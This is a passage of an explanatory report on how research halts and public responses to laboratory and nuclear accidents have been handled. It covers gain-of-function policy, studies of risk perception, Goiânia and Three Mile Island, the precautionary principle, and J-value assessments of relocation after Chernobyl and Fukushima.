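4. making it hardier or better at spreading;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

If a project merely "could potentially" have one of these results, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. The body can recommend a project only if the work falls outside the ban, so applicants may have to change their experiments. The policy does not define a substantial risk, and it describes a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", so people could easily disagree about the boundary between the two.

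Researchers must state in writing whether their work is covered, and their institution must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly falls under the ban, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its grants and up to five years of eligibility. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that a false certification could also expose an institution to claims for fraud against the government.

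These penalties give the ban more force than the voluntary parts of the 2014 pause had. They still depend on federal money, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require new legislation. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but those that take none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The policy generally allows purely computational work.

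Forty projects that NIH had suspended in 2025 were still paused when the policy came out. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, according to a *Science* report translated in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends once agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. NIH expected the guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows 180. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed the projects as paused and listed no such guidance from NIH.

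Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and thinks case-by-case review is sensible because no list could anticipate every experiment. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. How restrictive it is will depend largely on the missing guidance. A researcher who risks five years without grants may well avoid harmless work near the boundary of the ban.

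### How the halts compare

| Halt | Length | Coverage | Exit | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' call, 1974 | 7 months | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide | Meeting agreed on conditions | None known |
| Cambridge, 1976 | 7 months | P3 and P4 work in one city | Citizens' report and ordinance | Some moved to other US laboratories |
| Ice-minus, 1984 | 3 years | Outdoor trials of one bacterium | None set in advance | Company moved to another county |
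| Funding pause, 2014 | 38 months | Three groups of viruses, US money | New review procedure | Non-federal work could continue |
| Suspension, 2025 | Over 18 months so far | Any pathogen, US money | Guidance and a review body; ban remains | Too early to tell |

The two shortest halts were each set to end at a definite event, and the people in charge had a reason to reach it quickly. The later federal halts were to last until agencies wrote rules, and the agencies suffered little from delay.

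Work that moves abroad can cancel the benefit of a halt. Suppose a share *m* of the halted work moves to laboratories where each project is *k* times as likely to cause an escape. The halt then reduces escapes only if *m* × *k* is below 1. If a quarter of the work moves, the halt helps only if the new laboratories are less than four times as dangerous. Nobody has good estimates of either number for these cases.

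Restrictions have sent research abroad in individual cases. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a very secure military laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American rules required P4 confinement. The team failed, and the company Genentech succeeded first with a gene it had built chemically, which did not face the same restriction.

### Time for rules, or the wrong target

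Berg later defended Asilomar, arguing that scientists had won public trust by acting before anyone was hurt. The halt lasted only seven months, and researchers used the restricted years that followed to collect evidence. The fears proved largely unfounded, but nobody could have known that in 1974 because the necessary experiments had not been done. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to see the whole exercise as an overreaction. His criticism is reasonable when applied to the guidelines, which held back useful research for several years, but less convincing when applied to the halt.

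The European halt on engineered crops is harder to defend. AI Impacts links it to the mad cow disease crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved engineered crops. Public opposition rose sharply in the late 1990s, and governments stopped approving new engineered crops for about six years without agreeing on what evidence would persuade them to resume.

The gain-of-function pause may have missed the main danger. It would not have prevented the accidents of 2014, in which labs mishandled or lost track of ordinary pathogens. In 2016 NIH also decided that the pause did not cover a project it funded in Wuhan that combined parts of bat coronaviruses, because those viruses were not known to infect people. They were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have been its source, but many people would have expected the pause to cover them. Supporters reply that even a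 rare accident with an enhanced virus matters more, because it could start a pandemic while most ordinary accidents cannot. Both risks are real, but a funding ban addresses only the risk from enhanced viruses.

Recombinant DNA drew attention away from ordinary accidents in a similar way. The Birmingham smallpox escape came two years after NIH had set strict rules for hypothetical hybrids, and it involved a virus already known to be dangerous. NIH has now proposed replacing the 1976 guidelines with a policy for all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents this as stronger oversight with less red tape for low-risk work. According to an NIH comparison (2026), the policy would cover natural agents that cause human disease and require laboratories to report confirmed or possible staff infections. Public comments closed in October 2026, and NIH has not yet adopted the policy.

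## Reading and answering public fear

After an escape, people nearby have to decide whether to leave home, buy local food or keep their children indoors, usually before anyone has reliable figures. Their fear sometimes comes from misjudging the size of the risk, and officials often assume that it does. But people may also object to who bears the risk, or doubt that those in charge understand it, and better figures don't resolve either concern.

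### How people rate risks

In the late 1970s, psychologists in Oregon asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were 40 people from the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 students, 25 members of a business and service club, and 15 professional risk assessors. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The table shows where five of the items ranked, with 1 as the riskiest.

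| | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists, reviewed this and later work in *Perception of risk* (1987). The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other groups' ratings followed deaths only loosely, even when the researchers compared them with each group's own estimates of the deaths. League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but many expected it to kill thousands in a disastrous year.

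The researchers then asked people to score hazards on other qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary and how well science understands the harm. Many of these scores rose and fell together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis reduced them to two main dimensions. Dread covers hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many people at once, and that put the risk on some people while others benefit. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood. Reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored low on both. Dread predicted how much regulation people wanted better than unfamiliarity did.

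Slovic also explained that an accident that kills nobody can cause great alarm because people treat it as a signal of what may follow. They learn little from a train crash, because decades of records show how often trains crash, but a small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may mean that nobody understands the system.

This can be sound reasoning. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of plant is badly run and will have an accident every ten years on average, and a 90 per cent chance that it is well run and will have one every thousand years. They should then put the chance of an accident in the first year at about 1 per cent. If one happens, even if it hurts nobody, they should raise the chance that the plant is badly run to about 92 per cent, and the chance of another accident the next year to about 9 per cent.

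Other researchers have found similar dimensions in Hungary, Norway, Hong Kong and Japan, although the countries differed in which hazards worried people most. In 2016 Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the original study online with Americans and found much the same pattern.

The main criticism of these studies, made by the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, is that most of them average everyone's answers before analysing them. The two dimensions then account for most of the difference between hazards, but by his estimate only about a fifth of the difference between people. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people may say they dread a technology because they already think it is dangerous. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) add in *The social amplification of risk* that such studies do not explain why people notice some features of a risk and ignore others, and that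 they leave out social and cultural differences.

### How a small event becomes an expensive one

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the effects of an event can spread far beyond the people it harms.

1. Something happens, such as a leak, or someone reports that it has.
2. Messengers pass on the news. Scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends each select part of what they heard, interpret it and add to it.
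3. People react. They judge the event by their own values and those of their friends, ask whether worse will follow, and may start to avoid a place or product.
4. These reactions cause secondary costs, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new regulations and distrust. The costs then make news themselves, and the process repeats among people further away.

In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of a soft cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but total worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter.

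The process can also make people less worried than they should be. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. Reactions to a risk sometimes add to the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

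The framework predicts more alarm when coverage is heavy, experts argue in public, reports are dramatic and the subject brings frightening images to mind. American newspaper warnings about "killer bees", published years before any arrived, had at least the drama and the frightening images. Predicting which event will set off a large reaction is harder, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether anyone ever could. In 2012, Kasperson's *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* still called the approach a conceptual framework.

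The social amplification of risk framework is difficult to test because almost any outcome fits it. A strong public reaction can be called amplification and a weak one attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues also deny that there is a "true" risk separate from people's experience of it, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring amplification. Heavy coverage may cause alarm, but editors also give more space to events that already alarm their readers.

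*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* compares 128 hazard events and concludes that social processes substantially shaped their economic and social effects. In related analyses, the number of people exposed to a hazard predicted the public reaction better than the number killed or injured. Experiments are better than such comparisons at separating cause from effect. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information and had them pass messages along a chain. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially on a topic that people dread, and showing people the original information again did not correct this.

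For *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues wrote fictional news stories that gave the same facts about a risk. Readers rated the risk higher when the story also described an angry public meeting where residents distrusted the agency.

### Goiânia, 1987

On 13 September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal removed part of a cancer-treatment machine from a half-demolished clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. The clinic's owners had moved out almost two years earlier without telling the licensing authority that they had left the machine behind. The men sold the part to a junkyard, and on 21 September the capsule inside came open. It held caesium-137 in a powder that glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look and took home pieces the size of rice grains, and some rubbed the powder on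 their skin.

Several people fell ill, but doctors did not at first suspect radiation. One of the patients made the connection and took the remains of the capsule to the city's health department. On 29 September a physicist measured the radiation and began evacuating the area. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation sources*, staff at a stadium checked about 112,000 people over the next two months and found contamination on or inside 249. Twenty went into hospital, and four of them died, including a six-year-old girl.

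Under political and public pressure, the authorities in Goiania set the radiation levels for evacuating homes at roughly a tenth of the lowest values in international guidance, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). Workers demolished seven houses and removed more than 275 lorry loads of waste. The agency attributes the large volume of waste directly to the strict evacuation levels.

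The wider reaction began on 1 October, when a television journalist in São Paulo broadcast an emotional and exaggerated report. During two visits, Petterson collected figures on its effects in Goiânia and the surrounding state of Goiás (*Goiania Incident Case Study*, 1988).

| | Initial effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products, wholesale value | Down by up to 50% | About 90% of earlier prices by January 1988, with little change by April |
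| Manufactured goods, sale price | Down about 40% | Quick, after sellers replaced the labels |
| Hotels in the city | About 40% of rooms empty for six weeks | Near normal by April |
| Hot springs an hour away, hotel occupancy | Down 30 to 40% | Complete within two months |

All the major farm products came from outside the city, and none was ever found to be contaminated. Prices fell partly because wholesalers told farmers that nobody would want food from Goiás, bought it at half price and sold it elsewhere for nearly the normal amount. When farmers discovered this, they agreed to refuse low offers, and prices mostly recovered. Taxed sales fell by about 30 per cent in October and November, a loss of roughly a billion cruzados. Petterson converts this to $7 million in the case study but $20 million in an article, so the dollar figure is uncertain.

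Other Brazilians treated Goiânia's residents as contaminated. Petterson (1988) reports in *The Reality of Perception* that hotels turned them away, pilots and bus drivers refused to carry them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates stating that they were clean. In a survey the following May, 59 per cent said they had experienced discrimination outside the city.

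Petterson treats the queues at the stadium as a reaction to perceived risk, but joining them seems reasonable. The powder had spread unnoticed for a week, residents could not see or feel a small amount of it, and a check took a few hours. About one person in 450 turned out to be contaminated. People were also under real stress. Among the first 60,000 people checked, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting or similar symptoms, and none of those 5,000 was contaminated. By contrast, a hotel in Manaus refused all guests from Goiânia even though they posed almost no risk to it.

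The economic figures warrant some caution. They came largely from local officials and traders, and Petterson did not compare Goiás with a similar state that had no accident. Nevada helped pay for his second visit because it wanted to know whether fear alone could damage its economy if the federal government put a nuclear waste site there.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on Wednesday 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and overheated. The lieutenant governor told reporters that morning everything was under control. That afternoon, he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

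On Friday a helicopter measured a high radiation level directly above a vent. Federal officials in Washington mistook it for a reading outside the plant and recommended an evacuation, but the state's radiation experts disagreed. Governor Richard Thornburgh first advised everyone within 10 miles to stay indoors, then a few hours later advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. On Saturday evening a news report warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days. Federal experts had miscalculated, and the bubble could not have exploded.

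Thornburgh's advice covered roughly 3,500 people, but about 144,000 left, or about 40 per cent of those living within 15 miles. They typically travelled about 100 miles. In a telephone survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about 90 per cent of households that had left said the situation seemed dangerous, and more than 80 per cent said the information was confusing. Three quarters wanted to avoid the disorder of a forced evacuation, and about 60 per cent wanted to protect their children.

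The advice probably encouraged others to leave. The mother of a six-year-old had little reason to believe that the danger stopped at preschool age or at the five-mile line. Little radiation was released, so most of those who left would have been safe at home, but they were right to suspect that the officials did not understand the reactor. Engineers did not learn that about half the core had melted until the 1980s, when they could look inside.

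### Do people panic?

The departures from Three Mile Island were orderly. Disaster researchers usually reserve the word "panic" for flight or struggle in which people lose self-control and stop caring about others. Panic in this sense is rare. When a fire killed 165 people at a Kentucky nightclub in 1977, most guests tried to leave with their family or friends, and waiters led out the customers at their own tables. After the London bombings of July 2005, survivors described far more helping than selfishness. On 11 September 2001, about 99 per cent of the people below the impact floors of the World Trade Center got out, mostly in good order.

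Even famous cases of public fear may be exaggerated. Petterson compares Goiânia with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which supposedly sent Americans fleeing in terror. Historians now think newspapers inflated a few scattered incidents, and in a telephone survey that night, only about 2 per cent of households said they were listening to the play.

People sometimes panic when they believe they are about to be trapped, can see an escape route closing and feel that nobody will help. About 600 people died in Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903, many of them crushed against doors that were locked or hard to open. Fear of an invisible threat can also make people flee in ways that cause harm. When pneumonic plague appeared in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, hundreds of thousands of people left within days, including many private doctors. The outbreak killed about 50 people.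 Leaving was understandable, since this form of plague is usually fatal if untreated, but it could have spread the infection and it left patients with fewer doctors.

The evidence against panic is also weaker for escapes than for fires. Most of it comes from survivors of short, visible emergencies, who may not want to admit that they pushed past someone. The narrow definition of panic leaves out hoarding and discrimination, which caused most of the social damage in Goiânia. Officials can reasonably expect a warning not to start a stampede, but they should plan for people to avoid neighbours and products that are safe.

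Officials who expect the public to panic can do harm themselves, a pattern sociologists call elite panic. They may withhold a warning or send police where rescuers are needed. Two days after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Looting occurred, but the city's leaders also repeated rumours of mass murder in the stadium where people were sheltering. Searchers later found six bodies there, and none was a murder victim.

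### What false reassurance does later

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The government had not ruled out infection in people, but it considered the risk remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. In March 1996 it announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle.

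An official inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the announcement came. The campaign also left ministers less able to reassure anyone about other products, even when they had good evidence.

Officials can state the uncertainty at the start by saying what they have measured, what they don't yet know, how they are finding out and when they will next report. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that the figure might be wrong reduced it more. A statement such as "between 50 and 200 people may have been exposed, and we expect test results on Thursday" also lets people check whether officials keep their word.

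People also need to know what to do, whom the advice covers and why it covers them and not others. At Three Mile Island, officials would have had to explain why young children and pregnancies were more vulnerable, and what measurement would lead the governor to extend the advice. Agencies that disagree about a reading should settle the disagreement before they issue instructions, or admit that they disagree. Confusion at Three Mile Island eased somewhat after the NRC's Harold Denton arrived at the plant and became the main source of technical news.

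Behaviour can be more convincing than statements. In Goiânia, people whose homes had just been decontaminated watched whether the radiation workers would accept a glass of water or a cup of coffee. The Brazilian nuclear authority later recommended training such workers to explain the risks, because residents judged the danger by the workers' behaviour. The British minister's hamburger was a similar gesture, but the workers in Goiânia had much more evidence because they had measured the radiation in the homes.

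### Telling an error from an objection

A practical test is to ask people how large they think the harm is and what would change their minds. Someone who won't buy rice from Goiás because they think it is radioactive is wrong about a fact. A test result from a source they trust should help, and they don't need a lecture on how small the average risk is.

A person may instead accept the figures and still object. *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by the US National Research Council, gives the example of pesticides, which can make food cheaper and more plentiful for everyone while exposing farm workers to dangerous chemicals. A fall in the total danger to society may not comfort those workers. After Goiânia, the state of Rio de Janeiro quickly banned the burial of nuclear waste, although it was among Brazil's largest users of nuclear material. A neighbouring state asked to take Rio's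 waste could agree that the site was safe and still call the arrangement unfair. The remedies for such complaints are consent, compensation or a different site.

People who reject a figure because of who supplied it are showing distrust. More figures from the same agency will do little good, but letting residents choose an independent laboratory or take their own measurements may help. Independent measurements also protect the public if the agency is wrong.

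Most frightened people probably have several of these reasons at once, and some will claim to object on principle because it sounds better than fear. Businesses and politicians can exploit all of these reasons, as the wholesalers in Goiás did. Officials can start by correcting the factual error and seeing whether the objection remains. If people accept that the rice is clean but still don't want the waste buried in their district, repeating the test results won't address their objection.

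## Judging whether a response was proportionate

Fear can push officials into measures that do more harm than the danger, and a wish to avoid alarm can lead them to do too little. Courts and economists judge differently whether a response fits the danger. The legal test needs no numbers, so officials can use it on the first day. The economic methods need estimates of the harm avoided, which may take years to produce, but they can show that a measure everyone thought sensible was a poor use of money.

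### The four steps of the legal test

European courts apply a proportionality test to most public measures that restrict people's rights or property. A measure has to pass each step of the test in turn. The test grew out of limits that Prussian judges placed on the police in the nineteenth century.

1. Legitimate aim. The authority pursues a purpose that the law recognises, such as public health. Shielding local producers from competition would not count.
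2. Suitability. The measure can help to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity. No milder measure would achieve it equally well.
4. Balance. The harm to the people affected is not excessive compared with the benefit, even if nothing milder would work.

In August 2007, after foot-and-mouth virus leaked from Pirbright in Surrey, the British government banned the movement of livestock nationwide. Protecting farm animals was a legitimate aim, and the ban was suitable because moving infected animals spreads the disease. A ban around Surrey alone would have been milder, but on the first day nobody knew whether infected animals had left the county, so a national ban was probably necessary. It became harder to defend as the weeks passed without a case elsewhere, and even the September cases were near Pirbright.

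Most disputes concern the third step. Opponents can nearly always name a milder measure, and the authority then has to show that the milder one would have worked less well.

Judges rarely settle disputes over proportionality in detail. When a European institution has broad discretion, the courts check only for obvious error, misuse of power or a clear excess of its powers, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), so they can uphold a measure that was unwise.

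### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm may justify action before there is scientific certainty. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not help officials choose a measure.

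The European Commission tried to fill that gap. Before officials invoke the principle, they must identify a possible harm and ask scientists for as complete an evaluation as possible, including what remains unknown. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may choose to do nothing, fund research or simply warn people. If they choose a restriction, it should meet six conditions:

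- It is proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, and does not aim at zero risk.
- It treats comparable cases alike.
- It is consistent with measures in similar fields where the science is complete.
- Officials have compared the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. These include costs that nobody can put a price on, and health counts for more than money.
- Officials review it as new evidence arrives.
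- Someone is responsible for producing the missing evidence. For medicines and pesticides this is the manufacturer, but the Commission rejects that as a general rule.

Consistency is something definite that critics can check. In Goiânia, for instance, the authorities would have had to explain why they evacuated homes at much lower radiation levels than international guidance advised.

The first condition is weak because a government that chooses a very high level of protection can call almost any measure proportional to it, so much depends on an honest comparison of costs and benefits. The review condition is also weak because it depends on scientific progress and sets no date. If nobody does the research, a provisional measure can last indefinitely. The Commission insists that research must continue and that tight budgets should not excuse long delays, but the American halts on gain-of-function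 research lasted for years while agencies wrote new rules.

### Risks on both sides

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risk. Holding back a new drug until its safety is certain leaves patients exposed to the disease, and evacuating a town endangers hospital patients who have to be moved. A principle that forbids any action that might cause harm would therefore forbid these precautions too. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on the most vivid risk and overlook the risks of the remedy.

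The Commission's version avoids much of this objection because it requires officials to compare acting with not acting, but that makes it look much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Defenders usually answer that the principle gives extra weight to irreversible or catastrophic harm, and Sunstein himself accepts a limited form of this.

An example with invented figures shows why irreversible harm matters. Suppose an escaped organism has a 10 per cent chance of doing permanent damage worth $200 million, and stopping it for good would cost $30 million. The expected damage is $20 million, which is less than the cost of stopping it. But suppose the government could spend $5 million to contain it for a year while scientists find out whether it is harmful, and stopping it for good would then cost another $25 million. The government would need to pay that second sum only one time in ten, so the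 expected cost of this plan is $7.5 million, much less than that of doing nothing or stopping the organism immediately.

If the damage could instead be undone at any time for $25 million, the government could wait, at an expected cost of $2.5 million plus any harm in the meantime. The case for the temporary measure therefore depends on the damage being permanent and on someone using the year to learn.

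Catastrophic harm deserves extra weight because a society cannot recover from it and try again. A 1 per cent chance per year of losing everything becomes a chance of about 63 per cent over a century. A society that accepted every such risk with a good average outcome would probably not survive.

Both arguments can be abused. Almost anyone can describe a chain of events that ends in disaster, and if the imagined disaster is large enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh all the known harm and expense of preventing it. Officials can reasonably ask for some evidence that each step is possible. Precautions can also do permanent harm, as when a frail patient dies on an evacuation bus.

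### The J-value

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues introduced the J-value in 2006 to put a number on the balance between cost and benefit. The J stands for judgement. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, define it as the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to pay for the extra life expectancy. If J is above 1, the measure costs too much. The formula is

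J = (1 − ε) × (X / δX) × (C / G)

where

- C is the cost of the measure per person per year, spread over the person's remaining life;
- G is average income, measured as national output per head;
- X is the average remaining life expectancy;
- δX is the gain in life expectancy from the measure;
- ε (epsilon) is risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Thomas and Waddington put it at 0.91 for developed countries.

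The formula comes from a quality-of-life index that multiplies life expectancy by income raised to the power 1 − ε. A safety measure lengthens people's lives but leaves them less to spend. The most they should pay for it is the amount that leaves the index unchanged. The calculation uses average income for everyone, so a poor person's extra day of life counts as much as a rich person's.

Suppose a government is considering moving people out of a contaminated town. Average income is £30,000, the residents can expect to live another 40 years, and ε is 0.9. Moving costs £3,000 per person per year. If staying would shorten the average life by 0.1 years, or about five weeks, J is 0.1 × (40 / 0.1) × (3,000 / 30,000), which is 4. The move therefore costs four times what the benefit would justify. If staying would shorten the average life by a year, J is 0.4 and the government should move them. Cost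 and benefit balance when the loss is 0.4 years, or about five months.

Collins, a law lecturer at City University in London, has applied the same calculation to trade disputes between governments over whether a health rule is an unnecessary barrier to imports.

### Relocation after Chernobyl and Fukushima

*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) calculated J-values for people who left their homes permanently or for years.

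| Relocation | People moved | Share the J-value justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 115,000 | 26 to 62% |
| Chernobyl, after 1990 | 220,000 | None |
| Chernobyl, total | 335,000 | 9 to 22% |
| Fukushima, from 2011 | 160,000 | None |

The number of people for whom relocation was justified in 1986 depends on whether the authorities move individuals or whole communities. The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* explains that relocation was worthwhile for the 31,000 people who would otherwise have lost at least nine months of life. The number rises to 72,000 if the authorities move an entire community whenever 5 per cent of its residents reach that threshold.

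In the second Chernobyl relocation, even the 900 people at greatest risk would have lost only about three months of life by staying. Thomas's *J-value Guidance on Radiation Risk for Government, Media and Public* gives about the same figure for the worst-affected people at Fukushima, if they had stayed for the six years it took radiation to fall to the level at which Japan let people return.

Air pollution shortens the average Londoner's life by four and a half months, and nobody proposes evacuating London. By the Commission's standard of consistency, that is a strong argument against moving people to save them three months of life. It is not conclusive, because most Londoners can choose where to live and get something in return for the pollution, while in Fukushima a company's radioactive material landed on people's homes.

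Two other teams in the same research project reached similar conclusions by different methods. Mathematicians in Manchester simulated hundreds of large reactor accidents and found that relocation was not sensible in any of the scenarios they considered likely. A team at the Open University modelled a severe accident at an imaginary reactor in southern England and expected only 620 people to need permanent relocation. Thomas recommends cleaning up contaminated places so people can keep living there.

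### Deaths from leaving and deaths from staying

The J-value compares the benefit of moving people with the financial cost. At Fukushima, moving people also caused deaths. *Considerations in relation to off-site emergency procedures and response for nuclear accidents* (Ashley, Vaughan and colleagues, 2017) cites an official 2014 count of 1,793 deaths during evacuation and relocation, and none from radiation. The count for Fukushima Prefecture has since passed 2,300. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer.

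These figures count "disaster-related deaths", a legal category. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, explain that a local committee certifies such a death when the strain of evacuation has made an illness or injury worse, so that the family can receive condolence money. The committees have no uniform standard, sometimes decide without a medical evaluation, and see only the cases for which families apply, so the true number could be higher or lower. Some of these people would have had to leave home anyway because of the earthquake and tsunami.

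Estimates of how many radiation deaths the evacuation prevented are much lower. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University calculated in 2012 that it prevented at most 245.

The clearest comparison covers three nursing homes between 20 and 30 kilometres from the Fukushima plant. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than...?*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) used death rates before and after the evacuation to estimate how much life the 191 residents had lost. They did not adjust for the effects of the earthquake itself, but they ran the same calculation for two unevacuated homes in a nearby city, where death rates also rose, though by much less. The table gives the total days of life lost among residents, and its radiation figures also include 184 staff.

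| Scenario | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation within two weeks, as happened | 11,000, from the move |
| Evacuation 90 days later, to homes that were ready | 27, from radiation |
| No evacuation, 20 millisieverts in the first year | 1,100, from radiation |
| No evacuation, 100 millisieverts in the first year | 5,800, from radiation |

Japan's threshold for evacuation was a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts a year. The rapid evacuation shortened residents' lives by about two months on average. Even at five times the threshold, the whole group would have lost about half as much life by staying as it did by leaving.

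A wider study followed 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities until 2013. The risk of dying was 3.4 times as high for those who moved out at the time of the disaster as for those who stayed, according to *Public health after a nuclear disaster*. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 6.8. More than 50 hospital patients also died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*.

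The figures do not show that the staff chose badly. The three homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, and the government had told people there to stay indoors, but the staff left because they feared the reactors and were running out of medicine. Matsumoto and colleagues point out that damaged buildings and shortages often made staying impossible, whatever the radiation level. Nobody had planned for the milder option, which was to send in supplies and staff until somewhere suitable could take the residents.

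Staying indoors for two days would also cut people's radiation dose over the first week by about 60 per cent in a release like the one from Fukushima's second reactor, according to one calculation presented at the same symposium. But sheltering is not always enough, because doses within 30 kilometres might still exceed 100 millisieverts, a level at which international guidance calls for protective measures.

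British emergency plans already include this comparison. Ashley and colleagues describe a lower and an upper limit for each measure, based on the dose it would prevent. Officials should not evacuate people when the dose prevented would be below the lower limit, because the disruption would probably do more harm than the radiation, but they should always evacuate when it would be above the upper limit.

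### Objections to the J-value

The most common complaint about such studies is that they rely on hindsight. The researchers knew how much radiation had escaped, but in March 2011 the Japanese government did not know whether more would follow. Late that month, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have to leave. This uncertainty makes the initial evacuation much easier to defend than keeping people away for years. The complaint about hindsight is a weak defence of the second Chernobyl relocation, which began four years after the accident. An international study had concluded by 1992 that the relocation's health benefits could not justify it.

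The doses are uncertain as well, particularly at Chernobyl, where the calculation depends on data from that 1992 study. Researchers estimate the effect of low doses mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs, most of whom received their dose all at once. If low doses are more harmful than the models assume, the J-value would justify more relocation. But the error would have to be large to change the result for Fukushima, where even the worst-affected people stood to lose only about three months of life expectancy.

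A measure based on life expectancy also leaves out much of what people care about. WHO's *Chernobyl* reports that the accident's largest public health problem was its effect on mental health, which it attributes partly to a lack of accurate information. This could count for or against relocation, because people who stay may live in fear of contaminated ground, while people who leave may lose their work and neighbours. The J-value also does not account for the objection that a company should not be allowed to contaminate someone's home and then pay only for the days of life lost.

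Economists have also criticized the formula itself. In *Review of the J-value literature*, a report for the British safety regulator, Spackman concluded that the formula depends on strong assumptions about what people want and is much less robust than established methods. The usual British method is to survey people about how they would trade money against small changes in risk. Thomas and Waddington reply that the British figure comes from a 1997 survey of only 167 people, and that the method used to interpret the answers is invalid. Both sides were defending approaches they had worked with for years.

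The result is very sensitive to ε. With an average income of £30,000, the formula values a year of life at about £330,000 if ε is 0.91. The value halves if ε is 0.82, the lower end of a range that Thomas and Jones defended in an earlier reply to Spackman. They noted that the government's central figure was 1.0, and at 1.0 the formula gives a J of zero for every measure, however expensive. Thomas and Waddington based the figure of 0.91 on how countries behave, and with it they could predict life expectancy from income fairly well in 180 countries. That is useful evidence of what countries tend to do, but it does not establish how much they ought to spend.

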